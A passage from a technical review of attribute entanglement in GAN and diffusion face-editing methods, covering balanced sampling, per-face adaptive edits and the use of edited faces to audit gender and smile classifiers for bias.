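| StyleGAN, W | Plain | 0.20 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| StyleGAN, W | Balanced | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.09 |

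The balanced age direction in PGGAN still changes the male score almost as much as the young score (−0.13 against 0.14). The side effect is less than half that of the plain direction, but using the balanced direction to make a man look younger may still make his face more feminine. Projection did slightly better here, and it also did better for PGGAN's gender direction, where the young score fell by 0.02 with projection and 0.05 with balancing. The preprint describes balancing as slightly better than projection in PGGAN, while the revised paper describes the two methods as on par, which fits these mixed results better.

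In W, balancing left the age edit's effect on glasses almost unchanged and increased its effect on gender. It helped more with the gender edit, whose effect on smiling shrank from −0.22 to −0.10. Doubinsky and colleagues repeated the tests for the revised paper and added StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. For age edits in W, balancing reduced the average side effect from 0.076 to 0.046 in StyleGAN and from 0.077 to 0.051 in StyleGAN3, but increased it from 0.021 to 0.055 in StyleGAN2. The improvement for StyleGAN is much larger than in the preprint, so small differences in these tables may not be reliable.

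In W, balancing most clearly improved the edit for narrow eyes, an attribute closely associated with smiling. In StyleGAN3, balancing the two attributes cut this edit's average side effect from 0.120 to 0.055 and slightly strengthened the intended change.

### Why balancing resembles projection

Doubinsky and colleagues' balanced directions were unexpectedly close to perpendicular. A calculation in the linear model, which does not come from their papers, suggests that this happened because taking class averages from a balanced sample amounts to a partial projection.

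Suppose the scores for age and gender are a code's positions along unit directions $n_1$ and $n_2$, with a cosine $\rho$ of 0.4 between them. In Z this is also the correlation between the scores. Label a face "old" if its position along $n_1$ is above zero, and "male" if its position along $n_2$ is above zero. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* gives the standard formula for the share of faces with both labels:

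$$p_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi} = 0.315$$

The share of young women is also 0.315, which leaves 0.185 each for old women and young men. In a random sample, the average code of the old faces minus that of the young faces points exactly along $n_1$. An edit in this direction moves a face 0.40 units toward male for every unit of ageing.

To find the balanced direction, one needs the average code within each group. Manjunath and Wilhelm (2012), in *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density*, derive general formulas for averages of this kind. Here symmetry simplifies them. The average code is $a(n_1 + n_2)$ for old men and $b(n_1 - n_2)$ for old women, where

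$$a = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi} \times 0.315} \approx 0.632, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi} \times 0.185} \approx 1.081$$

The averages for young women and young men are the same vectors with the signs reversed. If all four groups have equal weight, subtracting the average for the young faces from the average for the old ones gives

$$d_1 = (a+b)\,n_1 - (b-a)\,n_2 \approx 1.713\,(n_1 - 0.262\,n_2)$$

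Projection would give $n_1 - 0.4\,n_2$. Both methods therefore subtract some of the gender direction from the age direction, but balancing subtracts only about two-thirds as much. For any $\rho$, the coefficient for balancing is

$$k = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin \rho$$

This is the correlation between the two yes-or-no labels, whereas projection uses the correlation between the underlying scores. The remaining movement toward male per unit of ageing is

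$$\frac{n_2^T d_1}{n_1^T d_1} = \frac{\rho - k}{1 - k\rho} = \frac{0.138}{0.895} \approx 0.15$$

Balancing reduces the side effect from 0.40 to about 0.15. Some of it remains because the old group is not neutral on gender even with equal numbers of men and women. Old men are on average 0.89 units to the male side of the boundary, while old women are 0.65 units to the female side. The old group therefore still averages 0.12 units to the male side, and the young group averages 0.12 units to the female side.

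The model predicts that balancing will remove about 60% of the side effect per unit of change in the target. In PGGAN, balancing removed about 55% of the age edit's effect on gender and about 75% of the glasses edit's. The agreement is only approximate, as expected from a model with two attributes, each present in half the faces.

### What the perpendicular directions mean

By symmetry, the balanced gender direction is proportional to $n_2 - k n_1$. Its cosine with the balanced age direction is

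$$\frac{\rho(1+k^2) - 2k}{1 + k^2 - 2k\rho} \approx -0.11$$

This is an angle of about 96 degrees, up from 66 degrees before balancing. When $\rho$ is small, the cosine is about $-0.27\rho$, so balanced directions for moderately correlated attributes should generally be close to perpendicular.

In the linear model, directions can control attributes independently without being perpendicular, although Doubinsky and colleagues suggest that perpendicularity may be necessary. Projecting each original direction against the other gives two independent controls whose cosine is −0.4, an angle of about 114 degrees. The balanced directions are nearly perpendicular because balancing stops partway between the original directions and these fully projected ones.

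This also explains why the side effects grew slightly when they projected the balanced directions to make them exactly perpendicular. In the linear model, the projection puts back some of the gender direction that balancing had removed, and the side effect rises from 0.15 to 0.26 per unit of ageing.

The model leaves out the rule that discards low-confidence faces. If the rule removed every face within one standard deviation of either boundary, the side effect would fall further, to about 0.08, but the cosine would be about −0.26, so the directions would be noticeably further from perpendicular. How well the model explains the near-right angles therefore depends on how many faces the rule removed.

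### Averages or a fitted boundary

Balancing the sample has much less effect if a support vector machine finds the direction than if the direction comes from the class averages, which change with the mix of faces. In the linear model, a face counts as old if its position along $n_1$ is positive, regardless of how many men are in the sample. With enough examples, balancing therefore doesn't move the best boundary between old and young, and the boundary's direction still has the full side effect of 0.40.

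In the revised paper, Doubinsky and colleagues found that editing glasses in PGGAN had an average side effect of 0.205 with an ordinary InterFaceGAN direction. This fell to 0.118 when they fitted a support vector machine with the same setting to a balanced sample, and to 0.069 when they allowed a wider margin between the classes, which makes the result more like a difference of averages. Using the difference between the class averages reduced it to 0.038, but also slightly weakened the intended change, from 0.326 to 0.286.

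For the same reason, balancing may do little for the age edit in W. In the earlier example with four points, the balanced class averages give (1, 0) for age and (0, 1) for glasses, the same directions that the support vector machine found, so a long age edit would still add glasses. Balancing changes how often each point appears in the sample, but it adds no information about the empty regions that the edit moves into.

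### Rare combinations

Drawing equally from every group requires enough faces in each, and young women with glasses are rare in PGGAN's output. Finding one more example of a rare combination may require generating a very large number of faces. Doubinsky and colleagues chose a sample of 1,000 partly because of the size of the smallest group. When they increased it to 10,000, which would require about 625 faces from each group, some groups probably ran out and the sample became unbalanced again.

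They then tried oversampling, which means using faces from the rare groups more than once. For PGGAN's glasses direction, the results were:

| Balanced sample | Change in glasses | Average side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 faces | 0.286 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 faces, no repeats | 0.415 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 faces, with repeats | 0.367 | 0.055 |

Oversampling kept most of the stronger effect on glasses and avoided much of the extra side effect. The stronger effect probably comes from smaller random errors in the averages. In the linear model with 512 coordinates, a direction computed from averages of 500 codes each has a cosine of only about 0.74 with the error-free direction, compared with about 0.96 when each average uses 5,000 different codes. These errors may affect projection more, because it relies on accurate directions for the attributes it holds fixed, so comparing the methods at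 1,000 examples could have put projection at a disadvantage.

Repeating a face adds no new information about its group. If a sample has only five young women with glasses and four of them have long hair, repeating each one many times also gives long hair more weight in the glasses direction. Doubinsky and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling can occasionally worsen side effects on unlabelled attributes in this way.

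*Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods* (2024) generates new faces by "sphere sampling", which draws codes from a normal distribution centred on the code of an existing face from an under-represented group. The paper uses this method to balance a dataset by age and gender, not to find editing directions. It might add little to a direction computed as a difference of averages, since codes scattered evenly around an example have that example as their average.

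Another option is to keep all the examples and weight them, instead of discarding common ones. In *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs*, Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2023) weight each starting code according to how many codes in the target group have the same combination of other attributes. Rare combinations are still represented by only a few faces.

The number of groups also doubles with each added attribute. Ten attributes make 1,024 groups, so a sample of 1,000 faces could not include one from each. Projection needs only one more direction for each added attribute.

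### Wrong labels and missing labels

Classification errors distort the rare groups most. Suppose 900 of 1,000 faces with glasses are old and 100 are young, and the classifier labels 5% of the old ones as young. The group labelled "young with glasses" then contains 45 old faces and 100 young ones, so almost a third of it is mislabelled. If half of the glasses sample comes from this group, about 66% of that sample will be old instead of the intended 50%. Discarding low-confidence labels should remove some of these errors, but not those the classifier makes confidently.

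The labels used to train the classifier are uncertain. *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimates that about 85% of CelebA's labels are correct. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The two labelers disagreed about glasses on 3 images, the male label on 23, smiling on 141, youth on 169 and narrow eyes on 394. Because they disagreed so often about narrow eyes, it is unclear what visible property the successful narrow-eyes edit in StyleGAN3 controls.

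A consistent bias in the classifier could make balancing overcorrect. If the classifier rates people as older when they wear glasses, a person with glasses has to look younger than a person without them to get the same age label. A sample balanced by these labels will contain faces with glasses that are younger, on average, than those without. The resulting edit would add glasses and make the face younger. Re-scoring with the same classifier could miss the change, because the glasses would raise the age score while the younger face lowered it.

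Balancing an attribute also requires labels for it. When *Sampling Generative Networks* used CelebA's Blurry label to make a direction for sharpening images, the edit also brightened them. The paper attributes this to annotators being more likely to call dark images blurry, but CelebA has no brightness label to balance. *Sampling Generative Networks* instead artificially blurred a large set of training images and subtracted the average code of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Each pair showed the same face in the same lighting, so the resulting direction changed sharpness without noticeably changing brightness.

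## Edits that adapt to the individual face

Projection and balanced sampling both produce one direction per attribute, which the editor adds to every face. But the direction that raises an attribute's score varies across the latent space, so a vector that changes only age in one face may also add glasses to another. From 2020 onward, several research groups instead computed a separate edit for each face.

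*StyleFlow* (Abdal, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) measured how much edits vary between faces by comparing the vectors its method chose for the same change, such as adding a smile. The angles between these vectors reached 36 degrees. Two unit vectors at that angle point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.81, but each still has a component of length 0.59 perpendicular to the other. In PGGAN, an overlap of only 0.38 between the age and glasses directions makes the age edit add glasses, so differences of the size found in *StyleFlow* could determine whether an edit has a side effect.

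### Conditioning on the other attributes

StyleFlow learns which latent codes go with which combinations of attributes. Abdal and colleagues generated 10,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and described each one with 17 numbers. Eight came from a Microsoft face-analysis service and covered age, gender, glasses, expression, facial hair, baldness and two head angles, and the other nine described the lighting. To avoid poor images, they moved each $w$ code 30% of the way toward the average, which probably also made unusual combinations of attributes rarer.

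They then trained a conditional normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns a Gaussian code $u$ into a StyleGAN code $w$ for a given list of attributes $a$:

$$w = \Phi(u, a)$$

The flow moves a point $x(t)$ from $u$ to $w$ with a velocity $\varphi(x(t), t, a)$ that the network computes. Training maximises the likelihood of the sampled codes given their attributes:

$$\log p(w \mid a) = \log \mathcal{N}(u; 0, I) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x(t)}\right) dt$$

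The integral accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space along the way. To edit a face, Abdal and colleagues run the flow backwards with the face's current attributes, change one entry of the list, and run it forwards again:

$$u = \Phi^{-1}(w, a), \qquad w' = \Phi(u, a')$$

StyleFlow's training objective does not penalise side effects. The method relies on the editor keeping the other entries of $a$ the same. It also applies each edit to only some of StyleGAN's layers (layers 4 to 7 for age). InterFaceGAN's glasses direction had almost no effect in those layers, so this restriction alone may prevent some of the glasses that age edits would otherwise add.

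### How conditioning can reproduce correlations

A calculation in the linear model, not taken from *StyleFlow*, shows why the choice of conditions matters. Suppose the codes are Gaussian, as in Z, and the flow receives only a code's position along the age direction. The simplest flow then shifts every code parallel to the regression line described earlier, so ageing a face by 3 units moves it 1.14 units toward glasses, as the plain InterFaceGAN direction does.

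If the flow also receives the position along the glasses direction, the editor can hold that position fixed. With the directions of all the listed attributes as the columns of $C$, the average code for a given list of positions $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid C^T z = a] = C(C^T C)^{-1} a$$

Changing one entry of $a$ moves this average along the projected direction for that attribute, so conditioning has the same effect as projection here, and the same weakness. If the list contains age and glasses but not gender, ageing a face by 3 units still moves it 1.03 units toward male.

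Abdal and colleagues found that editing gender with a flow trained on gender alone also changed age, while a flow trained on all the attributes together preserved age better. They suggest that a flow trained on one attribute has no information about how the others vary, so it changes several at once.

Even a listed attribute can drift if its label is coarse. The gender label in *StyleFlow* seems to be binary. Suppose that age and gender have a cosine of 0.4, and that the flow knows only which side of the gender boundary a face is on. For faces of average age with the same gender label, each unit of ageing still comes with an average shift toward male of

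$$0.4 \left(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\right) \approx 0.15$$

Balanced sampling, which also uses yes-or-no labels, left about the same amount.

The likelihood also does not determine which old face corresponds to which young one. Rotating the Gaussian codes by a different amount for each age would not change the likelihood, but ageing a face would then turn it into someone else. If StyleFlow keeps a person recognisable, the cause is probably the smoothness of the network rather than the objective.

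StyleFlow kept people recognisable in Abdal and colleagues' tests. After changes to pose, lighting and expression, a face-recognition network still matched 95% of the faces to the originals, compared with 30% for InterFaceGAN and 55% for GANSpace. The average cosine similarity was 0.941, compared with 0.895 for InterFaceGAN and 0.902 for GANSpace. Every percentage is a multiple of 5, so the test may have included as few as 20 faces. When StyleFlow's edits weren't restricted to certain layers, its similarity was 0.923, so the restriction accounts for about two-fifths of its advantage over InterFaceGAN.

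These tests leave out age, gender and glasses, the edits most prone to side effects. Abdal and colleagues don't report how often other attributes stayed the same. Their closest measure is a test of whether the order of the edits changes the result. The final head pose differed by 1.64 on average with StyleFlow and by about 10 with both InterFaceGAN and GANSpace.

StyleFlow's main benefit may come from choosing a different endpoint for each face. Its curved paths do not seem essential, because Abdal and colleagues report that StyleFlow still beat its competitors when they replaced each path with a straight line between the same two codes.

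### Penalising changes to other attributes

Yao, Newson and colleagues (2021), in *A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos*, made the preservation of other attributes part of the training objective. They converted the 30,000 photographs of CelebA-HQ into codes in the extended W space of StyleGAN2, and trained a classifier $C$ to predict the 40 CelebA labels directly from the codes. For each target attribute $k$, they then trained a separate network:

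$$T(w, \alpha) = w + \alpha f(w)$$

The function $f$ is a single linear layer. The direction therefore depends on the face, but each face moves in a straight line. Leaving out the averages over the training codes, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{i \neq k} (1 - \gamma_{ik})\, \left|C_i(T(w)) - C_i(w)\right| + 10\, \lVert T(w) - w \rVert$$

The first term is small when the classifier predicts the desired value of the target attribute. The second penalises changes in the predicted probabilities of all other attributes. The third keeps the edited code close to the original to preserve the person's identity.

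The term $\gamma_{ik}$ is the absolute correlation between attributes $i$ and $k$ in the training data. Yao and colleagues included it so that the penalty would not separate attributes that naturally occur together, such as a chubby face and a double chin. But it also weakens the penalty for the side effects that the data make most likely. If the labels are as strongly correlated as the scores of PGGAN's faces, the penalty on an age edit has a weight of about 0.65 for changes in glasses and 0.58 for changes in gender, compared with 0.98 for changes in smiling.

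Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Nonlinear Latent Transformation for Conditional Face Editing*, introduced AdaTrans, which divides an edit into several steps, five by default:

$$w_{\text{edit}} = w + \sum_{t=1}^{5} s_t\, n_t$$

At each step, a network uses the current code and the desired attributes to choose a unit direction $n_t$ and a step size $s_t$ between 0 and 1. One network handles all the attributes. Its training objective also has three terms:

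$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid G(w_{\text{edit}})) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5} \log q(w_t) + \lVert w_{\text{edit}} - w \rVert$$

The first term uses an image classifier to score the edited face on every listed attribute, including those the edit should preserve. The second uses $q$, a separate model of how StyleGAN's codes are distributed, to discourage steps into regions with few codes. The third favours short edits. Huang, Ma and colleagues choose the desired attributes at random during training, so training also covers combinations that are rare in the photographs. AdaTrans does not weaken its penalty for correlated attributes.

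### Scoring the code or the picture

The Latent Transformer predicts side effects from the code, whereas AdaTrans generates the edited face and classifies the picture. This difference matters in the earlier example with two coordinates. Glasses appear there when the sum of the coordinates is positive, but a classifier trained on the codes could learn, as the support vector machine did, that glasses depend only on the second coordinate.

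Moving the young face without glasses from (−1, −2) to (3, −2) makes it old and adds glasses. The code classifier would still predict no glasses, so the Latent Transformer's attribute penalty would be zero. Only the distance penalty would discourage the edit, by favouring the shorter move to (1, −2). AdaTrans would penalise the edit because it detects glasses in the image generated from (3, −2). StyleFlow would avoid the problem because it has learned that old faces without glasses have codes at (1, −2).

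Both penalty methods did better than fixed directions in their own tests. Yao and colleagues edited 1,000 FFHQ photographs at ten strengths and plotted how often other attributes stayed the same against how often the target changed. For beard, gender and smiling, all methods did well. For the remaining attributes, the Latent Transformer preserved more than InterFaceGAN and GANSpace at the same level of target change, and its identity scores were comparable or better. When Yao and colleagues removed the attribute penalty, changing gender could add a beard and changing age could alter the mouth.

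Huang, Ma and colleagues increased each method's edit strength until up to 99% of the targets had changed. AdaTrans preserved attributes and identity better than InterFaceGAN, StyleFlow and the Latent Transformer. The researchers also turned children under 10 into people over 70, and the faces in their examples gained no glasses. Identity scores fell sharply in this test, as expected with such a large age gap. Both groups report preservation rates only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

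AdaTrans can also learn from relatively few labelled faces. The preprint version reports satisfactory results with 128 labelled examples per attribute, compared with 512, but failure with 32. It also shows that a simpler version, without adaptive step sizes or the model of the code distribution, sometimes closed people's eyes when changing gender or glasses.

### Using the gradient at each face

An editor can also adapt an existing direction without training a new network. In *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, Han, Yang and Fu (2021) pass each face through an attribute classifier and compute how its score changes with the latent code. For attribute $X$, the resulting direction at code $w$ is

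$$d_X(w) = \frac{\nabla_w H_X(G(w))}{\lVert \nabla_w H_X(G(w)) \rVert}$$

where $H_X$ is the classifier's score for the generated image $G(w)$. They mix this with a fixed direction $d_X$, which comes from InterFaceGAN by default:

$$\hat d_X(w) = \lambda\, d_X + (1 - \lambda)\, d_X(w)$$

They do this for both the target attribute and the attribute to hold fixed, then project the second direction out of the first. After a step of length 0.1, they recompute everything at the new latent code.

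To choose the mixture, they counted how often the held attribute stayed the same at different levels of success in changing the target attribute. The area under this curve is roughly the average share of faces that kept the held attribute. The table shows this area, averaged over pairs of attributes, for six of the 25 mixtures they tried.

| Direction for the target | Held attribute: fixed direction | Held attribute: gradient at each face |
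| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 0.866 | 0.900 |
| 75% fixed, 25% gradient | 0.874 | 0.903 |
| Gradient only | 0.830 | 0.839 |

Adapting the avoided direction to each face accounts for almost all of the improvement over fixed directions. For an age edit with glasses held fixed, a general age direction works quite well, but the method needs the direction that adds glasses to that particular face. This finding fits the earlier explanation of why projection fails in W.

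Han and colleagues also averaged the gradients from many faces to make a new fixed direction for each attribute. In their example images, these directions worked about as well as InterFaceGAN's. This suggests that variation between faces causes more of the side effects than a badly estimated average direction does, though a few images are weak evidence.

Using only the gradient for the target did worst, probably because a classifier's gradient is noisy. It can point toward small changes that raise the classifier's score without making the face look much older. Han and colleagues' images show that the method can fail to change the target when the fixed direction is left out.

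They then asked 100 people which edited images looked natural, changed the target and preserved the held attribute. The participants were satisfied with 69.7% of the results from the new method, 62.1% from InterFaceGAN with projection and 35.4% from GANSpace. The new method's lead over InterFaceGAN was larger for gender edits with expression held fixed, at 76.4% against 51.9%. Because people judged the images, a shared classifier error cannot explain the result. The study did not measure identity separately.

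### Several directions for one attribute

Naveh and Hel-Or adapt the edit in another sense. They give each attribute its own subspace, which lets the editor choose what a change in age or gender involves. One person might associate gender mainly with hairstyle, another with the shape of the face or a beard. Smiling and head pose each needed only one main direction, while age and gender each had several that changed the face in visibly different ways.

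The subspaces were trained on 2,000 generated faces. In one part of the objective, a face's coordinates for one attribute are replaced with those of another randomly chosen face. Classifiers check that this attribute now matches the second face and that the other attributes still match the first. Another part penalises overlap between the subspaces.

To test for side effects, Naveh and Hel-Or drew new values for all the attributes independently and edited 1,000 faces to match. They then computed the correlation between the changes in each pair of attribute scores. These are the absolute values:

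| Method | Age and glasses | Age and gender | Smiling and pose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeFa | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| InterFaceGAN | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| StyleFlow | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Subspace editing, one direction each | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

StyleFlow links age and glasses less strongly than InterFaceGAN does, but it links age and gender at least as strongly. Subspace editing does best, but it has an advantage because the classifiers used to score the edits also guided its training.

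Even a perfect editor might not score zero. If it gives every face the requested values, each change is the new value minus the old one, so correlations among the old values make the changes correlated even when the new values are independent. If the old and new values have the same variance, the correlation between the changes is half the original correlation. A correlation of 0.4 between age and gender would therefore give 0.2 without any side effects. StyleFlow's score of 0.58 is well above this.

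### What the tests count as preserved

The Latent Transformer aged faces without adding glasses in the examples from Yao and colleagues, but in those from Huang, Ma and colleagues it added them, as did StyleFlow and InterFaceGAN. Huang, Ma and colleagues retrained the Latent Transformer on FFHQ with a different classifier and strengthened each edit until the target attribute changed. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so a method that appears disentangled in one test may not be with other data or stronger edits.

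The methods also differ in what they try to preserve and who checks the result:

| Method | What keeps other attributes fixed | How its developers checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleFlow | Unchanged entries in the attribute list | Separate face-recognition network; no attribute preservation rate |
| Latent Transformer | Penalty on the other CelebA labels | Attribute classifier that none of the compared methods had used |
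| Instance-aware search | Projection against chosen attributes | Second classifier, and 100 people |
| AdaTrans | Penalty on all listed attributes | Second classifier |

The main comparison for AdaTrans uses only gender, glasses and youth. For an age edit, the preservation rate therefore seems to cover only gender and glasses, which the training objective already protects. The rate shows that the training penalty works, but it does not measure whether the edit changes hair, clothes or the background. Huang, Ma and colleagues list preserving the background as future work.

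The Latent Transformer's preservation rate is an average over the other attributes, so, like mean-AD, it can hide a single serious side effect.

In the instance-aware search, and apparently in AdaTrans, the second classifier was trained on the same labels as the first, so it may make the same errors.

### Face editors from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work uses diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. Editing one attribute can still change others in these models. In *LatRef-Diff*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give age and glasses as an example of the correlations that make precise editing difficult. They describe earlier diffusion editors that move a code along a direction from a linear classifier, much as InterFaceGAN does, and replace these directions with codes that describe the style of an attribute.

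Recent comparisons still show familiar side effects. According to *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), two earlier editing methods changed a person's gender when removing a smile. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) reports that its baseline also added makeup when used to add bangs to a man. Fixed directions also remain in use. *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models* (2025) finds them from at most ten pairs of synthetic images, in a latent space it calls highly entangled.

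Many evaluations do not measure attribute preservation. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) compares face editors by how well the result matches the text instruction and whether it looks like the same person. InstructPix2Pix scored 0.71 for matching the instruction and 0.92 for identity, while DragFlow scored 0.55 and 0.98. An edit could add unrequested glasses and still score high on identity.

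*Flux-Sculptor* (2025) measures attribute preservation by comparing a classifier's output on the edited portrait with the original portrait's labels. The classifier's average accuracy is 91.8%, so even an editor that changed nothing would probably score only about 92%.

In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures for diffusion models. Their method shifts a small set of internal features associated with an attribute, by amounts that depend on how active those features are for the face. They intend it for studying the model, not as a finished editor. They score each method by dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in the other attributes, using a classifier's raw outputs, so a higher score is better. The table also gives the identity similarity for the "young" edit.

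| Method | Smiling: ratio | Young: ratio | Young: identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction, no edit | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Boundary | 1.23 | 1.41 | 0.55 |
| Asyrp | 3.20 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| SwiftEdit | 3.36 | 1.54 | 0.36 |
| CASL | 4.47 | 1.82 | 0.39 |

Every method except Boundary had a better ratio for smiling than for youth. CASL's "young" edit changed the other attributes, on average, more than half as much as the target. Some of this change comes from imperfect reconstruction, since the scores also change when the model recreates a photograph without editing it. Of these methods, CASL had the best ratio for youth, but Boundary preserved identity better.

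He and colleagues did not test StyleFlow, the Latent Transformer, the instance-aware search or AdaTrans, and their ratio is on a different scale from the preservation rates for those methods. We therefore cannot tell from their figures whether diffusion editors have smaller side effects than the adaptive GAN editors.

A further improvement would be to use different models to guide an edit and to judge it. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) does this for images in general. Qwen, a model that can answer questions about pictures, helps select the edits, and another model, Gemma, answers yes-or-no questions about the original and the result. The change in Gemma's probability of answering "yes" measures how well the edit preserved each property. For an ageing edit, such questions could cover clothing or the background as well as glasses, without new training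 labels.

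## Testing face classifiers with edited faces

Side effects are especially costly when an edit serves as an experiment. To find out whether a classifier relies on hair length, researchers can lengthen the hair on a generated face and see whether the classifier's output changes. But if the edit also makes the face look more feminine, the classifier may be responding to that instead. Roughly, the change in the output is

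$$\Delta f \approx \beta_{\text{hair}}\, \Delta_{\text{hair}} + \beta_{\text{gender}}\, \Delta_{\text{gender}}$$

Each $\Delta$ on the right is how much the edit changes an attribute, and each $\beta$ is how strongly the classifier responds to that attribute. The experiment measures only the total. To get $\beta_{\text{hair}}$ from it, researchers must either use an edit that leaves gender unchanged or measure the change in gender and correct for it.

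### Lipstick and a smile detector

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues published an early version of their smile-detector audit in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (2019). They tested a network that classified 89% of CelebA photographs correctly. The faces they edited came from a small GAN with 128-dimensional latent codes, also trained on CelebA.

They fitted the attribute directions to CelebA's labels rather than to classifier scores. This required latent codes for real photographs, so they trained another network to estimate those codes. For each attribute, they took 800 codes with the label and 800 without, and fitted a flat boundary to 80% of the combined set.

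The Smiling and Male labels were balanced in these groups. If smiling had not been balanced, the makeup direction could have added a smile, and the detector's response would have been correct.

They measured the detector's sensitivity to an attribute by re-scoring, but here the classifier is the thing under test. The measure is the average change in the detector's probability of a smile after a step of length one along the attribute's direction. They also counted how often an edit reversed the detector's yes-or-no answer:

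| Edit | "Smiling" became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" became "smiling" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Add stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Add a goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Remove beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Add heavy makeup | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Add lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |

Each percentage is out of the faces that initially received the first answer. For example, adding lipstick changed 16.3% of the "not smiling" answers to "smiling".

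The results of five of the six edits may reflect a single bias. The detector labeled more faces "smiling" after edits that add makeup or remove facial hair, and fewer after edits that add facial hair. Denton and colleagues found that the makeup direction sometimes also changed beards and hair length, despite the balanced labels. Women smile more often than men in CelebA, so the detector may have learned to treat all the features that distinguish women from men as evidence of a smile. In that case, the 16.3% does not measure the effect of lipstick alone. The sixth edit, which makes faces younger, doesn't fit this explanation. Young faces in CelebA are more often female, so the bias should have added "smiling" labels, but the edit mostly removed them.

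Unedited photographs cannot separate the effect of lipstick on the detector from the effect of gender either. The detector missed 11.3% of smiles from people without lipstick and 4.2% from people with it. Grouping people by gender label gave almost the same figures, with 11.2% missed for people labelled male and 5.0% for everyone else.

Denton and colleagues looked at the edited faces to check that the mouths had not changed. The expression stayed constant for many directions, but the high-cheekbones direction changed the mouth, so they drew no conclusion about bias from it. They left a check by outside raters to future work and said it would help distinguish bias in the detector from bias in the generator or the labels.

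They wanted the detector to work equally well for all genders, but they did not edit the Male label. They objected to its binary form and worried that the edit would change a set of correlated features that people conventionally read as signs of gender. They also worried that publishing the results might suggest that men and women do and should look that way. They recommend editing mostly objective features, such as facial hair and makeup. However, a makeup edit that also removes a beard changes some of the same correlated features, so choosing a more objective label doesn't fully avoid the problem.

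### What photographs of parliamentarians suggested

The best-known evidence of bias in gender classifiers comes from real photographs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

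These error rates show which group the systems classified least accurately, but not which features caused the errors. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated the causes in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, using a similar set of 1,204 portraits and IBM's Watson classifier. They changed the brightness of the skin but not the shape of the face or the hairstyle. When they lightened the skin in the portraits of 212 darker-skinned women, the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.1 for 87% of the women with one method and for 77% with a second, more realistic method.

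Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. This is true of most portraits, but the effect is larger among those that Watson misclassified. Watson misclassified about 35 of the 212 women, and lightening the skin corrected five of these errors with the first method and nine with the second, which is between a seventh and a quarter of them.

Most of the misclassified women had short hair. Watson's accuracy for women was:

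| | Darker-skinned | Lighter-skinned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

In these portraits, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. Hair length could therefore explain part of the difference in accuracy between the groups, but not all of it, because accuracy was lower for darker-skinned women at both hair lengths. Muthukumar and colleagues did not edit the hair, because they knew of no convincing way to change a hairstyle while keeping everything else the same.

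### Grids of eight matched faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used a GAN to make such edits. They varied skin tone, hair length and gender together. Their generator was a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. The procedure was:

1. Generate 5,000 random faces and pay people to rate each one for gender, age, skin tone, hair length, facial hair, makeup and smiling.
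2. Fit a direction in latent space for each attribute.
3. Use projection to make each direction perpendicular to the fitted directions of the other attributes.
4. Take a random code and move it to a point where the fitted boundaries for skin tone, hair length and gender meet.
5. From there, generate a face for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. This gives a grid of eight faces.
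6. Repeat the previous two steps to make 1,000 grids, then have people rate all 8,000 faces.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used human ratings in step 1 because a classifier's biases could have affected the directions. Five people rated every face for each attribute and for how fake it looked. Collecting the 520,000 ratings for 13,000 faces took about ten hours and cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents per rating.

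In the examples, shortening the hair with the plain direction also made faces look more masculine, and projection removed this change. Projection made little difference to skin tone edits because the skin tone direction was already nearly perpendicular to the others. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues made the edits in what they call the "style space", apparently W, where perpendicular directions do not guarantee independent edits.

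Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore labeled each face by its final ratings instead of the intended attributes. If an edit was meant to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, the face counted as a man. They also removed faces that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin tone or hair length, which left 5,713 faces. They then removed children and teenagers to match the parliamentarians, which left 5,335.

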